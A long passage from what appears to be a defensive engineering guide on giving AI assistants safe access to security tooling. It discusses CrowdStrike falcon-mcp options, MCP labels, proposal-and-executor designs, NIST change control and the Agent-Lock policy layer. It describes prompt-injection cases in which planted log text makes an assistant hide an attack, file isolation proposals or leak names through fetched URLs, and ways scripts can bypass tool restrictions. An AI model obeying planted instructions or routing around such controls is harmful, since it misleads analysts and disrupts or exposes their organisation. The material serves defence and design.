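Planted text is easy to spot in the original log, because a sentence addressed to an AI model looks odd in a user name field. But the reviewer needs a reason to open the log. In the summaries that Pandey and Bhujang corrupted, the model usually omitted the attack or played it down instead of calling it harmless, so the reviewer had no suspicious verdict to check.

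Spot checks can make a reviewer more likely to trust a false explanation. Pasquini and colleagues noticed that their agents added true details to the attacker's false explanation that weren't in the planted text, such as the exact version of the web server. A reviewer who checks the version finds it correct and may trust the rest.

Knowing who wrote each field helps. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) recommends separating what a cloud provider records from what the client supplies, and connecting events only through the provider's fields. In a web log, for example, the client supplies the browser string and the server records the time of the request. This separation protects less if the attacker can tamper with the recording system.

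To detect forged records, the reviewer needs a second source. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) suggests checking whether different kinds of monitoring data are consistent, but warns that related sensors can agree and still be wrong. On PAY-DB-02, the EDR alert, the assistant's summary and the ticket may look like three pieces of evidence when they all come from the same sensor. The firewall's record of the connection would be a separate source, as would the on-call engineer, who knows about the payroll job without reading any log.

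## Separating tools that answer questions from tools that change systems

A read-only assistant can still be wrong about a server, but it can't isolate the server, so the mistake produces a bad answer instead of an outage. This is true whether the model invented its evidence or an attacker planted it, so making the assistant read-only is the obvious first precaution. A team can enforce this restriction in several places, some of which are easy to bypass.

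### Five places for the restriction

| Place | How the restriction works | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt | The standing instructions tell the model not to change anything | Any write call that the model makes anyway, by mistake or because of planted text |
| The tool list | The application around the model leaves write tools out of the list it sends | Calls from other applications that use the same server, and write tools with a wrong label |
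| The server | The MCP server doesn't offer write tools and refuses calls to them | Requests that use the same credential but go straight to the vendor's API |
| The credential | The vendor's API refuses requests outside the credential's scopes | Everything else the scope covers, and requests with another credential |
| The network | The assistant's machine has no connection to the interface that makes changes | Requests to any reachable system that can make the change on the assistant's behalf |

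The rows run from weakest to strongest, because each restriction can still work when the ones above it have failed. A model that ignores its prompt can't use a tool that the server blocks, and a script that bypasses the server can't make the change if its credential lacks the required scope. This order holds only if each restriction is set up properly, since a short tool list gives more protection than a credential with every scope enabled.

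An instruction in the prompt is still worth writing, since one was enough to stop the flagged commands on Shah's harmless records. But nothing enforces the instruction if a model doesn't follow it.

A further step is to filter the list of tools the model receives. Microsoft's *MCPToolFilter interface* describes a filter with two settings, a list of permitted tool names and a read-only switch that relies on the server's own labels for which tools are read-only. A model that never receives the description of an isolation tool is unlikely to call it. But the tool still exists on the server, and if a colleague connects a second assistant without the filter, that assistant will have access to it.

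### CrowdStrike's falcon-mcp server

CrowdStrike's MCP server, falcon-mcp, connects assistants to its security platform, Falcon. Its controls over which tools an assistant gets are unusually detailed and easy to misread. According to CrowdStrike's *falcon-mcp*, the software is now in maintenance mode and will receive only security and dependency fixes. The company recommends a hosted successor, CrowdStrike MCP, where tool access follows the Falcon roles the customer already manages. Existing installations of falcon-mcp will keep working, and CrowdStrike tells customers to stay with falcon-mcp if the successor isn't available in their cloud region yet.

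The server groups its 141 tools into modules, such as one for hosts and one for detections. According to CrowdStrike's *CLI Commands*, all modules load by default and read-only mode is off. Although the hosts module has no isolation tool, other modules can change firewall rules, disable protection policies, release quarantined files and start automated workflows. An assistant with a suitable credential might therefore cut off PAY-DB-02 through a firewall rule, or through an isolation workflow if the organisation has built one.

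Loading fewer modules only partly limits write access, because each module's read and write tools load together. CrowdStrike's *Hosts* lists three tools for the hosts module. Two search for computers and fetch their details, and the third adds or removes tags. Falcon can use tags to sort computers into groups, and the groups determine which security policies apply. CrowdStrike warns that changing a tag may change a computer's security posture. An assistant that tidied up the tags on PAY-DB-02 could move the server into a group with weaker protection or a firewall policy meant for laptops.

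An upgrade can also add write tools to a module. An earlier edition of CrowdStrike's *Module Overview* listed only read scopes for the hosts and detections modules. The current edition lists write scopes for both, because CrowdStrike has added write tools to them. A team that enabled these modules for searching and later upgraded would have gained the write tools without changing a setting. If its credential still had only read scopes, the API would refuse the new calls, which is a good reason to restrict both the server and the credential.

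According to CrowdStrike's *Changelog*, options for individual tools arrived only after the server already had write tools for firewall rules, policies and quarantine. There are now three such options besides `--modules`, and the server resolves conflicts between them in a fixed order:

1. `--exclude-tools` removes the tools it names, whatever the other options contain.
2. `--read-only` removes every write tool, even one that `--tools` names.
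3. `--tools` adds the tools it names, including tools from modules that aren't loaded.
4. `--modules` determines which tools are available to begin with.

The option most likely to mislead is `--tools`. On its own, it gives the assistant only the tools it names. Together with `--modules`, it adds them to everything in those modules. Suppose an administrator wants the assistant to look up computers and search detections, and considers these two configurations:

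```
A: falcon-mcp --modules hosts --tools falcon_search_detections
B: falcon-mcp --read-only --modules hosts --tools falcon_search_detections
```

Apart from the server's own status tools, the assistant gets the following:

| Tool | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| `falcon_search_hosts` | Yes | Yes |
| `falcon_get_host_details` | Yes | Yes |
| `falcon_search_detections` | Yes | Yes |
| `falcon_manage_host_grouping_tags` | Yes | No |

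Configuration A includes the tag tool, even though it looks like a short list of permitted tools. In configuration B, the tag tool would stay unavailable even if the administrator named it under `--tools`. CrowdStrike's server also won't start if an option names a tool that doesn't exist, so a misspelled exclusion can't leave a tool available unnoticed.

A list of 141 tools takes up a lot of a model's context window. CrowdStrike's *Dynamic Mode* describes giving the assistant only three tools instead. One lists the catalogue, another searches it, and `falcon_execute_tool` runs whichever tool the model names. The restrictions still apply, because the server leaves withheld tools out of the catalogue and refuses to run them. But the chat application now receives a single tool for both searches and changes, and that tool has no read-only label. An application that asks for confirmation before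 every unlabelled call would interrupt the analyst for each search. If it also offers an "always allow" button, she will probably press it, and later write calls would then run without confirmation.

### Why scopes alone do not suffice

CrowdStrike's read and write scopes don't match the division between tools that answer questions and tools that change systems. According to CrowdStrike's *Module Overview*, the module that searches the company's log store requires a scope called NGSIEM: WRITE, even though it only runs searches. This is probably because a program has to create a search job before it can collect the results. The module for investigating user identities also needs a write scope. It uses GraphQL, a query language in which one address can serve both lookups and changes. If a team refused the assistant's credential every write scope, the assistant would lose log search, which it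 needs for almost any question about PAY-DB-02.

The opposite problem is more serious, because a scope that a team grants for a small change can permit a large one. The tag tool needs Hosts: WRITE. CrowdStrike's *Public/devices.ps1*, part of the company's toolkit for PowerShell scripts, lists that scope as the requirement for both adding a tag and isolating a computer.

A credential that can tag PAY-DB-02 can therefore also isolate it, release it from isolation, suppress its detections or hide it. According to CrowdStrike's developer reference, *Hosts*, hiding a host deletes it from the system, and Falcon then reports no new detections for it. Hiding the payroll server would help an intruder on it at least as much as releasing it from isolation.

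So the lack of an isolation tool in falcon-mcp protects PAY-DB-02 only from requests that go through falcon-mcp. The server needs the credential's secret to work, and an administrator may keep it in a settings file. If the assistant also has a tool that runs scripts on the machine holding that file, a script could read the secret and send an isolation request directly to the API. The API would accept the request if the team had granted Hosts: WRITE to allow tagging.

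Microsoft divides permissions differently in Defender, where *add or remove machine tags* requires a separate permission from the one for isolation.

| Task | CrowdStrike scope | Defender permission for an application |
|---|---|---|
| Tag a computer | Hosts: WRITE | Machine.ReadWrite.All |
| Isolate a computer | Hosts: WRITE | Machine.Isolate |
| Release it from isolation | Hosts: WRITE | Machine.Isolate |

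With Defender, a team can let an assistant maintain tags without letting it isolate devices. But both vendors use the same permission for isolating a device and releasing it, and neither vendor's scope is limited to particular devices. A program with permission to isolate laptops can therefore send the same request for PAY-DB-02, unless another control restricts which devices it may act on.

A network gateway can make a finer distinction than CrowdStrike's scopes. Tagging and isolation use different paths within the same CrowdStrike address, and the isolation request includes the name of the action. A gateway that decrypts the assistant's outgoing requests could allow the path for tags and block the one for host actions. An ordinary firewall rule could not separate searches from isolation orders, because both go to the same address. The organisation would have to maintain the gateway's rules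 as the API changes, and the gateway would become another machine that handles sensitive credentials. For most teams, giving up the tag tool is probably simpler.

### Labels that developers write themselves

MCP lets a server label its tools with annotations. Setting `readOnlyHint` to true marks a tool as not modifying anything. `destructiveHint` distinguishes tools that may delete or overwrite something from tools that only add. The MCP specification calls these labels hints because the server's developer supplies them and the protocol has no way to check them. It warns applications not to base decisions about tool use on labels from a server they don't trust. Under the specification's defaults, an application should assume that a tool without these labels can write and may be destructive.

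The function that registers tools in falcon-mcp reverses those defaults. According to CrowdStrike's *Module Development*, it marks every new tool as read-only and non-destructive unless the developer overrides the labels. This saves effort in a server made up largely of searches. But if a developer adds a write tool and forgets the override, the tool ships with the wrong labels. An application that skips confirmation for read-only tools would run it without confirmation, and a filter like Microsoft's would let it into a read-only assistant. CrowdStrike's guide tells developers to write a test for the labels, but a developer who forgets that the tool needs an override may well forget it in the test too.

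CrowdStrike's documentation doesn't state whether `--read-only` relies on these labels. It seems likely to, since the catalogue in dynamic mode shows a read-only flag for each tool and other software works this way. For example, *Tool Filtering*, which covers an MCP server from the website software maker Umbraco, states that read-only mode registers only tools with the `readOnlyHint` label. If falcon-mcp does the same, one forgotten override would defeat the option for that tool, and configuration B above would depend on a developer labelling the tag tool correctly.

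Labels in falcon-mcp have been wrong before. The changelog records a correction to `destructiveHint` on write tools, made after CrowdStrike introduced the filter options. That correction concerned how dangerous a write tool is, so it doesn't show that a write tool ever got past `--read-only`. With `--debug` on, the server logs the name of each tool it withholds, so an administrator can compare that list with the write tools in the documentation. The comparison is worth repeating after every upgrade.

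A tool can be correctly labeled non-destructive and still interrupt a service. CrowdStrike's guide defines `destructiveHint` by whether a tool deletes or destroys data, and its table marks tools that trigger an action as non-destructive. Isolating a server deletes no data, so a developer who followed the guide could label an isolation tool non-destructive. An application that asks for confirmation only before destructive calls would then take payroll offline without asking. A SOC should keep its own list of destructive tools instead of relying on the label, and the list should include any write tool that interrupts a service.

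### Separate addresses, and servers that include isolation

Microsoft Sentinel, which stores and searches security logs, groups its MCP tools into collections, each with its own address. When Microsoft introduced the tools in late 2025, one collection searched stored data, another fetched incidents and alerts for triage, and a third helped users build agents. An administrator who connects an assistant only to the search collection's address doesn't have to exclude the agent-building tools by name.

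This is easier to understand than four interacting options, and anyone reviewing the assistant's settings can easily see which collections it uses. But the collections are organized by job, and a job can involve both reading and writing. Microsoft could add a write tool to a collection that has none, as CrowdStrike did with its hosts module. Somebody can also end the separation by adding a second address to the assistant's settings, if the user's sign-in has the rights for it, so the roles behind the sign-in still matter as much as the addresses.

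Third-party servers tend to offer more than falcon-mcp does. Strike48's *crowdstrike falcon*, a plugin for the same platform, can isolate a computer, release it and run commands on it. Its documentation warns that the plugin is read-write and that customers should connect it only to agents meant to have that level of authority. With this plugin, or with MenkW's server for Defender, a team that wants an assistant only to answer questions has to remove its ability to change systems.

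Some developers choose the safer default of read-only access. *MCP server for the CrowdStrike Falcon platform*, a different project from CrowdStrike's own, allows writes only if the administrator sets the `--allow-writes` option. However, its setup instructions include that option in the sample configuration for one chat application but not in the one for another. Anyone who copies the first sample gets write access without deciding to enable it.

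### An assistant that proposes and a service that executes

With a read-only assistant, the analyst carries out the isolation herself. That is enough for many SOCs, since finding the button takes a few seconds. If the organisation also wants the assistant to prepare actions, it can divide the work between two identities, each with its own credential.

The first identity belongs to the assistant. It can read alerts and logs, and it has one write tool, which files proposals in a store it can't otherwise change. The second belongs to a small service, the executor, which can isolate computers. The executor contains no language model and never reads the logs. It accepts only proposals that a person has approved, checks each one against the change records and sends the request to the EDR product.

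A proposal for PAY-DB-02 might contain these fields:

```
{
  "action": "isolate_host",
  "device_id": "(the EDR product's ID for the server)",
  "hostname": "PAY-DB-02",
  "reason": "Database service started a command shell",
  "evidence": ["alert 4471", "firewall log, 02:07"],
  "valid_until": "02:40"
}
```

The executor runs the proposed action on the device with the given ID, and it accepts only actions from a fixed list. It first looks up the device's name and stops if that differs from the name in the proposal. Without this check, an approver could see the name of a test laptop and approve an action on the payroll server. The executor ignores the reason and the evidence, which are for the approver, so text planted in either field can't change what it does. The time limit keeps an old proposal from taking effect when the reasons for it no longer apply.

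The executor needs CrowdStrike's Hosts: WRITE scope to isolate a computer, but that scope also lets it hide computers and suppress detections. The API doesn't block those extra actions, so the fixed list in the executor's code has to exclude them. An attacker who took over the executor could use all of them, so the service should be small enough to review properly, and few people should be able to change it.

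Filing a proposal is a write operation, and the organisation has to check what else it triggers. Suppose proposals are filed as ordinary tickets, and the ticket system starts an isolation playbook whenever a ticket has the category "confirmed compromise". If the assistant can choose the category, it can trigger isolation without approval. An assistant that can edit tickets might also change a proposal after the duty manager has approved it, or mark it as approved. Its write access to the ticket system should be limited to adding proposals.

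### How this relates to published design patterns

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner et al., 2025) assumes that a model may follow planted instructions. Its principle is that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger a consequential action. The paper describes six patterns that give up some of an agent's flexibility for this protection, three of which are particularly relevant to a SOC.

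In the action-selector pattern, the model only translates a request into one of a fixed set of actions and never sees the results. That would stop a planted log entry from influencing it, but it would also prevent the assistant from using logs to determine whether PAY-DB-02 is compromised.

In the plan-then-execute pattern, the agent fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any untrusted data. For the analyst's question, it might plan to list the server's alerts, fetch its connections and summarise both. An instruction hidden in a log then can't add an isolation call, but it can still corrupt the summary. The fixed plan also prevents the agent from following up on something unexpected in the first result, and such follow-up is much of the work in an investigation.

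The dual-LLM pattern uses two models. One reads the untrusted text and has no tools, while the other calls the tools and refers to the first model's output only by placeholders, without reading it. The proposal-and-executor design is similar but replaces the second model with ordinary software. Unlike in the dual-LLM pattern, untrusted logs influence which proposals the assistant files, so planted text can lead to an isolation if the approver believes the proposal. The design moves the decision to a person, who can phone the on-call engineer, but it doesn't make the evidence more reliable.

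Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is easier to apply. It names three properties and recommends that an agent have no more than two of them in one session:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs to process untrustworthy input, access sensitive systems or data, and change systems should work under supervision, such as a person's approval. A SOC assistant processes untrustworthy input, because attackers can write parts of the logs it reads, and those logs and alerts are sensitive. It therefore shouldn't be able to change systems. The executor can change systems and has access to sensitive ones, but it doesn't process untrustworthy input, at least if it ignores the free text in proposals.

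A strict reading of the rule would also forbid the assistant from filing a proposal, since adding a record to the store changes its state. That seems too strict to be useful, because an unapproved proposal only takes up somebody's time. But the more the assistant can do with its one write tool, the less useful the separation is. An attacker could use planted text to make the assistant file hundreds of proposals, in the hope that a tired approver accepts the wrong one. A limit on open proposals would help prevent this.

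The case for these designs rests on reasoning about what an agent can reach, not on attack rates measured in working SOCs. The lack of measurements matters less for separating read and write tools than it would for a filter, because an administrator can check in a few minutes whether a credential can isolate a server, while only testing can show how many planted commands a filter catches.

### Read tools can still leak data

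A tool that changes nothing inside the organisation can still send information out of it. Suppose an attacker plants a log entry on PAY-DB-02 with an instruction to look up further details at a web address, adding the names of the payroll administrators to the end of the address. If the assistant follows the instruction using a tool that fetches web pages, the request delivers the names to the attacker's server. The tool could still be accurately labelled read-only, since it only retrieved a page.

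Under Meta's rule, such a tool gives the assistant the third property because it communicates externally. A team can remove the tool or restrict it to a few trusted services, such as a reputation database for network addresses. The same applies to any chat window that loads images from outside addresses, since a model can also put data into an image's address.

Read tools also differ in how much they expose. In falcon-mcp, some search leaked-credential records or the prompts that people have sent to other AI agents. `--read-only` doesn't exclude a tool just because its results are sensitive. CrowdStrike's example combines `--read-only` with a separate exclusion for a tool that runs read-only commands on a live computer, which implies that `--read-only` alone leaves that tool available. Displaying a file changes nothing, but if the file contains a password, the password would then be in the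 model's context and perhaps in the chat history.

By default, falcon-mcp accepts connections only from the machine it runs on. According to CrowdStrike's *Configuration*, if an administrator opens it to the network without setting an access key, anyone who can reach the port can call every tool with the organisation's credentials, even without using the assistant. The server logs a warning but starts anyway. In read-only mode, a stranger could still read whatever the assistant can, but couldn't change a tag.

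### The design applied to PAY-DB-02

For the payroll server, the two identities fit together like this:

```
Analyst
   |  "Is PAY-DB-02 compromised?"
   v
Assistant ------ credential 1: read and search -----> alerts, logs, CMDB
   |
   |  can add a proposal, can't edit or approve one
   v
Proposal store <------ approval ------ Duty manager
   |
   |  approved proposals only
   v
Executor ------- credential 2: can isolate ---------> EDR interface
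```

If the EDR product is CrowdStrike's, credential 1 includes NGSIEM: WRITE, which the log search requires, but not Hosts: WRITE. The assistant therefore can't change tags, so analysts change them in the console. The two secrets are on different machines. If both were in one settings file, a script on that machine could use either, and they would not be separated in practice. A network rule lets the assistant's machine reach the proposal store but not the executor.

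At 02:10 the analyst asks her question, and the assistant answers that the server is probably compromised. When she types "can you stop it?", the assistant again takes the question as an order, but it can only file a proposal, so PAY-DB-02 stays on the network. The duty manager sees the proposal and has the analyst phone the on-call engineer, who stops the payroll job cleanly. The manager then approves the isolation, and the executor carries it out.

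The result is the same if a planted log entry prompted the proposal, except that the deception now has to be discovered during the phone call. The engineer may say that the supposed attack is a backup he scheduled himself. If he knows nothing that contradicts the forged evidence, the isolation will probably go ahead after the job has been safely stopped.

The SOC also needs a way to isolate the server if the proposal store or the executor is down during a real attack, so a few analysts should keep permission to do this in the console under their own names. That route already exists and doesn't involve the assistant, unless someone has given the assistant a tool that can operate the console through an analyst's signed-in browser.

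## Putting change control into rules a machine can check

In the payroll design, the executor checks each proposal against the change records before it isolates anything. It can do that only if somebody has written the organisation's change rules as conditions that software can evaluate. An executor cannot evaluate "Take care with production systems during a freeze", so the rule has to list the production systems, the freeze's start and end times, and the people who can approve an exception.

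### What the NIST controls leave open

A common starting point is *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), a catalogue of safeguards from NIST, the US standards institute. FedRAMP's *Configuration Management (CM)* reproduces the 56 entries on configurations and changes. FedRAMP is the US programme that approves cloud services for federal agencies. Many entries contain blanks that each organisation has to fill in.

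| Control | What it requires | What the organisation must decide for PAY-DB-02 |
|---|---|---|
| CM-3 | Decide which types of change need approval, review each one and keep records | Whether host isolation is one of these types |
| CM-3(1) | Use software to notify the approvers and prevent the change until they approve | Who can approve at 02:10 on a Saturday |
| CM-3(8) | Prevent or restrict changes in defined circumstances | When the freeze applies, and to which actions |
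| CM-5(4) | Require two people to authorise changes to chosen components | Whether the payroll server is one of these components |
| CM-8(4) | Record who is responsible for each component | Which role answers for the server at night |

CM-3(1) would fix the main weakness of the isolation interfaces, which is that they run a command whether or not anyone has approved it. But FedRAMP includes CM-3(1) only in Class D, its most demanding class, and doesn't include CM-3(8) or CM-5(4) in any class. A cloud provider could therefore meet FedRAMP's list with a change freeze that is recorded in a calendar but not enforced by software.

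Isolation also fits under two entries in the catalogue. NIST's discussion of CM-3, reproduced in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CM-3*, covers unscheduled changes, so urgency alone doesn't exempt an action from change control. *IR-4(2) Dynamic Reconfiguration*, myctrl.tools' copy of the other entry, says that isolating parts of a system can be part of the incident response capability, within time frames the organisation sets. The entries are compatible, but a SOC could rely on one and the change team on the other, and they would discover the disagreement during an attack. They should agree beforehand, in writing, that isolation is both a response action and a change.

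### Containment that can be approved in advance

Approval of a standard change covers a type of action, so the type has to be narrow enough for the approver to foresee what each instance will interrupt. That is fairly easy for office laptops but hard for servers, because two servers with the same label in the CMDB may do completely different work.

NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025) suggests that organisations consider automating some containment actions, such as quarantining malware, moving a compromised computer to an isolated network or halting an infected container. NIST classes this as a consideration, so an organisation could follow the guidance without automating containment. It recommends more firmly that incident handlers be able to choose containment actions by hand, either instead of automation or alongside it. An organisation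 that relied on automatic containment alone would not be following the guidance.

The division below is one reasonable way to apply the three change types to response actions, but an organisation would have to adjust it to its own systems.

| Response action | Change type | Main condition or reason |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate one office laptop | Standard | One user, a time limit and a cap on the number of laptops |
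| Quarantine a file on one laptop | Standard | The software can restore the file |
| Block one outside address | Standard | The address isn't on a list of suppliers and update servers |
| Disable an ordinary user's account | Standard | No scheduled job signs in with it |
| Isolate one of 20 identical web servers | Standard | At least 15 of them stay connected |
| Isolate a database server | Emergency | Only the owner knows what is running |
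| Disable an administrator's or a service account | Emergency | Other systems may depend on it |
| Kill a process on a server | Emergency | There is no undo |
| Wipe a computer remotely | Normal | Isolation has already stopped the spread, so the wipe can wait |

The last row follows from the difference between containing an attack and removing it. Once a laptop is off the network, an intruder can't use it to reach other machines. A technician can then wipe it on Monday with the usual approval, so an assistant that proposes a wipe at 02:10 is probably proposing it too early.

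For software to apply a standard change, the approval has to include the limits. A rule for laptops might look like this:

```
standard_change: isolate_office_laptop
  target:          laptop assigned to one user, online now
  evidence:        high-severity EDR alert and one other source
  limit:           5 laptops per hour, 20 per day
  duration:        60 minutes, then page an analyst
  way_back:        release from isolation
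  during_freeze:   allowed
  rule_expires:    after 3 months, unless the change team renews it
```

The rule includes the words "online now" because an isolation order for an offline computer can stay pending and take effect days after the alert. The freeze needs its own line because people disagree about whether a freeze also stops changes approved in advance, and if the rule doesn't settle this, the programmer who writes the executor will do so unintentionally.

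NIST also suggests choosing containment measures partly by how long they will last, with examples ranging from a workaround removed within hours to a permanent solution. In the laptop rule, the software pages an analyst after an hour, and the analyst releases the laptop or extends the isolation. The software doesn't release the laptop itself because that could put an intruder back on the network.

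CM-8(3) in the NIST catalogue already comes close to a standard change for isolation. Under this control, an organisation uses software to detect hardware or programs that don't belong on its network and chooses a response, such as isolating them. This is a good candidate for advance approval because the company probably doesn't depend on an unknown device plugged in at a branch office. However, the device may be a server that somebody forgot to register.

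### Containment as an emergency change

Isolating PAY-DB-02 needs an emergency change. NIST says an incident response policy usually specifies which roles have the authority to disconnect or shut down systems. Senior leaders may reserve decisions about critical services, and system owners may have useful knowledge of priorities. In the payroll example, the duty manager has the authority to approve the isolation, and the on-call engineer can advise on priorities. Software can require both people's involvement by accepting approval only from someone on the duty managers' list, and only after someone has recorded a call to the owner.

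The rule also has to cover an engineer who doesn't answer. If his consent were always required, an intruder could stay on the payroll server because a phone was on silent. The rule might let the duty manager decide alone after ten minutes and two recorded calls. NIST warns that deliberately delaying containment to watch an attacker gives the attacker time to compromise other systems, and an accidental delay is no safer.

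An emergency change can skip the scheduled meeting of the change advisory board, the group that reviews proposed changes, and it usually has to skip testing. It should still include identifying the right machine, checking the approver's authority and stating how to undo the action. These are the steps a tired person is most likely to get wrong, and they take seconds if the software fills in the details.

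Somebody other than the approver should lead the review, with the SOC, the payroll team and the change team present. NIST recommends no fixed deadline, but describes meetings near the end of the recovery that cover what happened, what actions people took and how well they worked. The reviewers should also ask whether the isolation had to be handled as an emergency. It may have been the right action but one that could have waited until the engineer called back.

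A script can do part of the review every night without a meeting. CM-3(7) in the NIST catalogue requires organisations to look for unauthorised changes at set intervals. The script can compare the EDR product's list of isolations with the approved tickets and report any isolation that has no ticket. It can also count how many response actions the SOC filed as emergencies. If the same kind of action keeps appearing, the change team can turn it into a standard change with limits, which is better than having people use an emergency exemption every day.

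### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

People can approve a type of change in advance without realising how much it covers. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to its EDR software that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, according to Microsoft's estimate. The incident didn't involve an attacker or an AI assistant.

Many customers had arranged for new versions of the software to reach a few test machines first and the rest later. This staged rollout covered only the program itself. The faulty file was a content update, one of the small, frequent files that tell the program what to look for, and these went to all customers' machines regardless of the stages. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but that didn't repair the machines that had already crashed, and technicians had to fix many of them by hand.

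In change control terms, customers had accepted content updates as a standard change, with no limit on how many machines an update could reach and no reliable way to reverse it. CrowdStrike later began releasing these updates in stages and gave customers some control over when they receive them.

An isolated computer is much easier to restore than one that can't start after a faulty software update. But one isolation request can name hundreds of computers, so a mistaken order can also reach many machines before anybody reacts. The cap in the laptop rule would limit the same mistake to five laptops in the first hour. The outage also shows that a staged rollout protects machines only from the changes it covers. Similarly, a freeze on the SOC's playbooks doesn't stop an identity product that has its own isolation command.

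### Agent-Lock: records and proposals

Agent-Lock, which Addington presented at a workshop in February 2026, applies rules of this kind to an AI agent's proposals. It is a software layer between the agent and the interfaces that carry out response actions. A Python program without a language model makes the decisions, so the same proposal and records always lead to the same decision.

Agent-Lock reads seven sets of records. The entries for PAY-DB-02 are invented.

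| Records | Contents | PAY-DB-02 at 02:10 |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | Each system's importance, from Tier 0 to Tier 3, and its owner | Tier 1, payroll team |
| Identities | Which accounts belong to administrators, executives or services | The database runs under a service account |
| Time | Business hours, freezes and maintenance windows | Quarter-end freeze, no maintenance window |
| Changes | Tickets with their approvers, scope and permitted actions | No ticket permits isolation |
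| Budgets | How many disruptive actions the agent may take in a period | None used tonight |
| Topology | Connections that monitoring and sign-in depend on | None runs through this server |
| Provenance | A trust score for each source of evidence | EDR alerts 0.90, browser strings 0.20 |

Before the agent sees a log entry, Agent-Lock removes or neutralises text that resembles an instruction and tags each field with its source. Such filters can miss text that fits its surroundings, as Shah's tests showed, so Agent-Lock doesn't rely on filtering alone.

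The agent then has to submit its proposal in a fixed format. With Addington's field names, a proposal for the payroll server would look like this:

```
{
  "action_type": "ISOLATE_HOST",
  "target": "PAY-DB-02",
  "justification": "Database service started a shell",
  "risk_level": "HIGH",
  "preconditions": [
    {
      "name": "shell_started_by_database",
      "source": "EDR",
      "artifact_ref": "alert 4471",
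      "confidence": 0.95
    }
  ],
  "rollback_plan": "release PAY-DB-02"
}
```

The preconditions are the useful part because each one refers to evidence that software can look up. Agent-Lock can confirm that alert 4471 exists and concerns this server. A correct format alone proves little, since a hijacked agent can fill in every field.

Addington's sample code looks up the trust score of whatever source the agent names in its first precondition. If the agent based its proposed action on a browser string but named the EDR product, the code would apply the EDR product's higher score. A production version would have to take the source from the evidence. It should also ignore the agent's values for risk and confidence, since a model that is wrong about the attack may be just as wrong about these.

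### Allow, escalate or block

Agent-Lock compares the proposal with its rules and returns one of three verdicts:

- ALLOW carries out the action, observes the outcome and updates the trust scores.
- ESCALATE pages a person, whose part in the approval is the subject of the next section.
- BLOCK returns an error to the agent.

Agent-Lock logs all three, but only ESCALATE alerts anybody.

The strictest rule protects Tier-0 assets, the systems on which control of everything else depends. A domain controller is the usual example, since it checks the sign-ins for a whole Windows network. In simplified form, the rule is:

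```
BLOCK if   the action is disruptive
      and  the target is a Tier-0 asset
```

Disruptive actions include isolating or shutting down a machine, revoking a user's access and changing access rules. The verdict under this rule doesn't depend on the evidence, so it stays the same even when an alert correctly identifies an intruder.

For disruptive actions on other important assets, the evidence must come from a source whose trust score exceeds a threshold. Agent-Lock adjusts the score after each incident:

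new score = (1 − η) × old score + η × outcome

The outcome is 1 if the evidence proved sound and 0 if it didn't, and η sets how fast the score moves. Suppose η is 0.1 and the threshold is 0.85. An EDR product with a score of 0.90 falls to 0.81 after one false alarm, so its alerts no longer justify a disruptive action. Three sound alerts in a row bring it back to about 0.86. The calculation is easy to audit, but with these values a single mistake disables the response for a while. An attacker who could cause false alarms might use them to disable it deliberately. A smaller η would make both problems less likely but would also leave a failing source trusted for longer.

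Budgets limit what the agent can do in total. An agent might disrupt a company through a series of small actions, each of which looks harmless. Addington provides for quotas per asset, per identity and per period, and gives one concrete rule:

count of medium-risk actions > 3, within less than 60 seconds → ESCALATE

This rule stops a burst of actions but not a steady stream. An agent that acts every 20 seconds takes its fourth action exactly 60 seconds after its first, so the rule never applies, and the agent could take 180 actions in an hour. An organisation would need an hourly or daily limit as well. Addington motivates the rule with an attack in which an agent stops the monitoring software and then changes an access rule. The rule would miss this attack too, because it involves only two actions.

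A reachability check is better suited to that attack. Agent-Lock keeps a map of the connections that monitoring and sign-in depend on, such as those to the log collectors and the EDR management service. Before allowing an action, it predicts which connections that action and the earlier ones would cut in total, and blocks the sequence if any essential system would become unreachable. This could prevent the isolation of a system whose label makes it look harmless. For example, isolating a Hyper-V server also cuts off its virtual machines, one of which may be a domain controller. The check can catch this only if the map records where each virtual machine runs.

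Addington has Agent-Lock choose the verdict that interrupts people least, but never allow an unsafe action to avoid an interruption. An approval system that pages someone for every blocked address would add to the alert fatigue in SOCs that Tariq and other researchers have written about.

### PAY-DB-02 through Agent-Lock

At 02:10 the proposal passes the format check. The server is in Tier 1, so the Tier-0 rule doesn't apply. The EDR alert's score of 0.90 is above the 0.85 threshold. The agent has used none of its budget, and isolation wouldn't cut off the log collectors or the sign-in service.

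That leaves the freeze. Addington includes freezes and tickets in the records but gives no sample rule for them, so the organisation has to write its own:

```
ESCALATE if  the action is disruptive
        and  a freeze covers the target
        and  no approved ticket permits the action
```

Agent-Lock escalates, and the duty manager gets a page. The server stays on the network until she decides. If a ticket had permitted the isolation, Agent-Lock could have allowed it even with the payroll job running, because none of the seven sets of records covers jobs in progress. The team could add a set that does, such as a list that the payroll software updates whenever a job starts or finishes.

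The verdict depends heavily on the server's entry in the CMDB.

| CMDB entry for PAY-DB-02 | Likely verdict | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 1, payroll | ESCALATE | The duty manager decides |
| Tier 0 by mistake | BLOCK | The agent gets an error, and no page goes out |
| Missing | BLOCK | The same, because Agent-Lock treats unknown machines as Tier 0 |
| Tier 3, test server outside the freeze | ALLOW, if the evidence is good enough | The payroll job fails |

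The last entry is the outdated one from the earlier example, so Agent-Lock would apply its rules correctly and still cause the outage. A rule could guard against this by checking recent traffic, since a test server rarely has hundreds of users connected to it.

Treating unknown machines as Tier 0 protects a server that somebody forgot to register. But it also protects a laptop that an intruder has plugged into the network, which is the kind of device that CM-8(3) lets organisations isolate automatically. To protect the server and still isolate the laptop automatically, an organisation would need a way to tell them apart, such as checking whether the device runs the company's EDR software.

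### Changing the rules

Rules that can take a server offline are part of a production system, so Addington puts them under change control too. Before a new version goes live, it needs review and approval, and the team replays old incidents through it to see which verdicts change. Every logged decision includes the version of the rules that was in force.

Such a replay would catch a plausible mistake. Suppose an engineer shortens the freeze rule to cover only servers labelled "production", but the payroll server is labelled "finance". Replaying the Saturday incident would return ALLOW where the old rules returned ESCALATE, and the reviewer could ask why.

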